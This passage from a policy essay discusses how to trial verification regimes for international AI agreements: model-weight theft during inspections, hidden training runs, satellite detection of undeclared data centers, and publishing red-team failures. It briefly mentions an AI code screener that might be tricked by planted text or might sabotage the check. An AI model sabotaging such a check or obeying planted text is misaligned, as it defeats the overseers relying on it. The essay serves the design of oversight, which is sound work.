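Inspectors at a data center might be able to steal the most valuable object on the site, an AI model, whereas weapons inspectors can learn secrets but cannot walk out with a warhead. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail. The host would still have its own copy, so checking that nothing was missing would not reveal the theft.

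The trial should therefore use a model that nobody would mind losing, much as the exercises in Norway used cobalt instead of plutonium. *A System Overview* suggests that a host could insist on inspection teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. The control team could secretly ask one inspector to try to take a marked file, to test whether the escorts or the other inspectors notice.

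A host that cheats can also exploit easy copying by training a model, sending a copy elsewhere and deleting the original before inspectors arrive. Diverting material from a chemical plant leaves a shortage that the host has to explain, but a hidden training run leaves only chip time unaccounted for. Organizers could schedule some visits a week after the red team has cleaned up, without giving the inspectors any sensor data from the training run. If the inspectors usually found nothing, negotiators would know that challenge inspections need support from continuous monitoring.

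### Searching for an undeclared site

The search for an undeclared site should be a separate exercise. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate what outside observers could notice at different sizes, measured in chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100:

| Chips | Power | Cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building of that size |
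| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary outdoor units, with all the computers in a 12-meter container |

The 128-GPU cluster would be almost invisible from above, so this search needs larger targets. Satellite images appear to reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts, but the evidence comes from one study. Its image-reading software found every site in the sample above that size and missed all four below it. These findings don't account for deliberate hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal 10,000 chips or, with difficulty, even 100,000.

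The exercise can use existing data centers, so nobody has to build a secret one. The control team could take a list of data centers in a region, get permission from the owners of a few, and remove those from the copy it gives the inspectors. The inspectors would then search for the missing sites using satellite images, electricity records and a limited number of visits.

If software analyzes the images, the region must include decoys, which are buildings that resemble data centers. Hospitals and factories with large cooling plants would test the image analysis. Cryptocurrency mines and smelters would test the electricity analysis, because they also use a lot of power day and night. Suppose the software checks 1,000 buildings, finds all 3 undeclared data centers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. Inspectors would have to visit 23 buildings, and 20 of those visits would be wasted. In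 a region without decoys, the false alarm rate would look much lower than it really is.

The software may also have learned the data centers' locations beforehand, since many large ones appear on public maps, so some of the targets should be new or absent from published lists. In a second round, the owners could try to hide their cooling equipment or make it look like part of a factory.

The trial should test other automated readers in the same way. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes using AI to screen companies' code for banned research, but warns that someone might trick the AI or that the AI might sabotage the check. The red team should be allowed to plant misleading text in any records that an AI will read.

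### Newer chips and larger clusters

The inspection procedures of the Chemical Weapons Convention have largely held up since 1997, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* A 118-week trial (about 27 months) could therefore end by certifying a method for chips and software that the leading companies no longer use.

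The organizers would have to keep the equipment and software unchanged during the scored weeks, or they would be combining results from different systems. Each result should have an expiry date. A major change in the chips or the serving software could trigger a ten-week retest, which would at least catch a serious loss of performance.

The choice of inspectors could also make the results misleading. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. A trial staffed with volunteers from leading AI companies might do much better than an inspectorate that has to hire at the lower salaries. The organizers should use the kind of people that a treaty's inspectorate could afford to hire.

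Size is a harder problem. Lucid is testing 16 chips, and a large data center may have 100,000. With one monitoring device for every eight chips, the small site needs 2 devices and the large one 12,500. If workers install one device in a thousand incorrectly, the small site will probably have no faults, while the large one will have about a dozen. Inspectors would then have to question even an honest host about every fault, and a cheating host could pass off a deliberate fault as another installation error.

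Organizers could repeat the trial at 16, 128 and 1,000 chips to see whether the error rates rise. They could also test installation alone, without any hidden training, at a large working data center. The control team would miswire a few devices and count how many the inspectors found. This would test the part of the system most likely to get worse with size, though it would not prove that the whole system works with 100,000 chips.

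### Would publishing the failures teach cheaters?

Some researchers already publish their attacks. Rahman and Tajdari released the code for their disguises and invited others to defeat their classifier. Publishing this material lets outsiders find flaws and rival governments check a system for themselves, but it may also help cheaters.

This objection is weaker for a powerful state, which can buy the same equipment and discover the flaws on its own, than for companies and smaller states that lack the money or expertise. Its strength also depends on how quickly the builders can repair a flaw. A software error may take days to fix, while a weakness in installed chips may last for years.

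The control team could publish the totals at once and the details after a fixed period, giving the builders time to make repairs. The deadline is important because the builders could otherwise keep an embarrassing result secret by never finishing the repair. The team could share the details of flaws that nobody can repair only with the parties to the agreement. Harack and colleagues recommend a similar division, with "transparent infrastructure" but "secret test content".

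### Companies or governments as hosts?

Companies own most of the suitable data centers and know how they work. Lucid Computing already offers outside researchers free access to a test space in a working data center in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their results. According to the company's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, the space has one equipment cabinet and no guaranteed GPUs, so it is better suited to testing meters and cables than to a full trial. Companies also have a stake in the outcome, since a good result could help them sell equipment or avoid stricter rules.

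*AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the American government organize red-team exercises at AI companies. It cites Eligible Receiver 97, a classified 1997 exercise in which a National Security Agency red team used only publicly available tools and still showed that the defenses of military networks and critical infrastructure were inadequate. The exercise is a good precedent for using government attackers, but it does not show that a government should also own the site. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies, intelligence agencies or a contest run by NIST, the American standards agency, could provide the red-teaming.

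The long blind test and the visit could be held at different sites. A publicly funded research cluster is better for the blind test, because few companies would want months of deliberate cheating next to their customers' data. The visit should take place at a company's data center, where the inspectors would deal with real staff and crowded machine rooms. Governments could supply the control team for both. States without advanced AI could also host, as Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, did when it played a nuclear power.

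### Should the United States and China take part from the start?

The reason to include rivals early is that each has to trust the result. A device that satisfies American inspectors may not satisfy Chinese ones, and an American red team may overlook tricks that a Chinese team would try. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls for more technical experts in unofficial talks between the two countries and for a key role for American national laboratories.

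But a joint trial would show each side which evasions the other had thought of. There may also be nobody to run it. Cankaya reports that participants at the Berkeley workshop found essentially no community in China working on AI verification for treaties. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, while the American process is voluntary, contested and incomplete.

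Parallel trials would be a more realistic start. AI Safety in China summarized the views of a Chinese expert who called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic but proposed "joint or parallel scenario exercises on AI-related risks". The two governments could agree on the claim, the minimum violation and the scoring, then each run the trial at home and exchange the totals. They could then jointly visit a cluster with no real secrets.

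Amodo cites a more ambitious model, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. By then, the United States had been testing inspection methods at home for 25 years. Governments preparing an AI agreement have much less time, but they could still run the first round of tests separately.

### Would trials delay an agreement?

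A government that opposes an agreement could always ask for another trial, and 118 weeks is a long time in AI. Some agreements do not need a trial. When the United States and China affirmed that humans should control nuclear weapons, neither made its own restraint depend on the other's, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. That worked because each side wanted the policy anyway. A limit on AI training is different because a country that obeyed it while its rival cheated could fall behind.

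Harack and colleagues argue that better verification makes more agreements on such limits possible. They give the example of the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, which new methods for checking missiles helped make possible. The participants in Berkeley were less sure. Some thought that a tested system would counter the most common argument for racing ahead, that rivals would not stop. Others replied that governments currently prefer to accelerate and that verification alone would not change their minds.

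Both views can be right, because trials remove only one obstacle. Trials also need not delay negotiations, as the chemical weapons trials showed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that more physical access can often make up for immature technology. An agreement could therefore begin with frequent visits and reduce them as the instruments pass their tests. To prevent stalling, the parties should agree in advance how many weeks the trial will run and what result they will accept.
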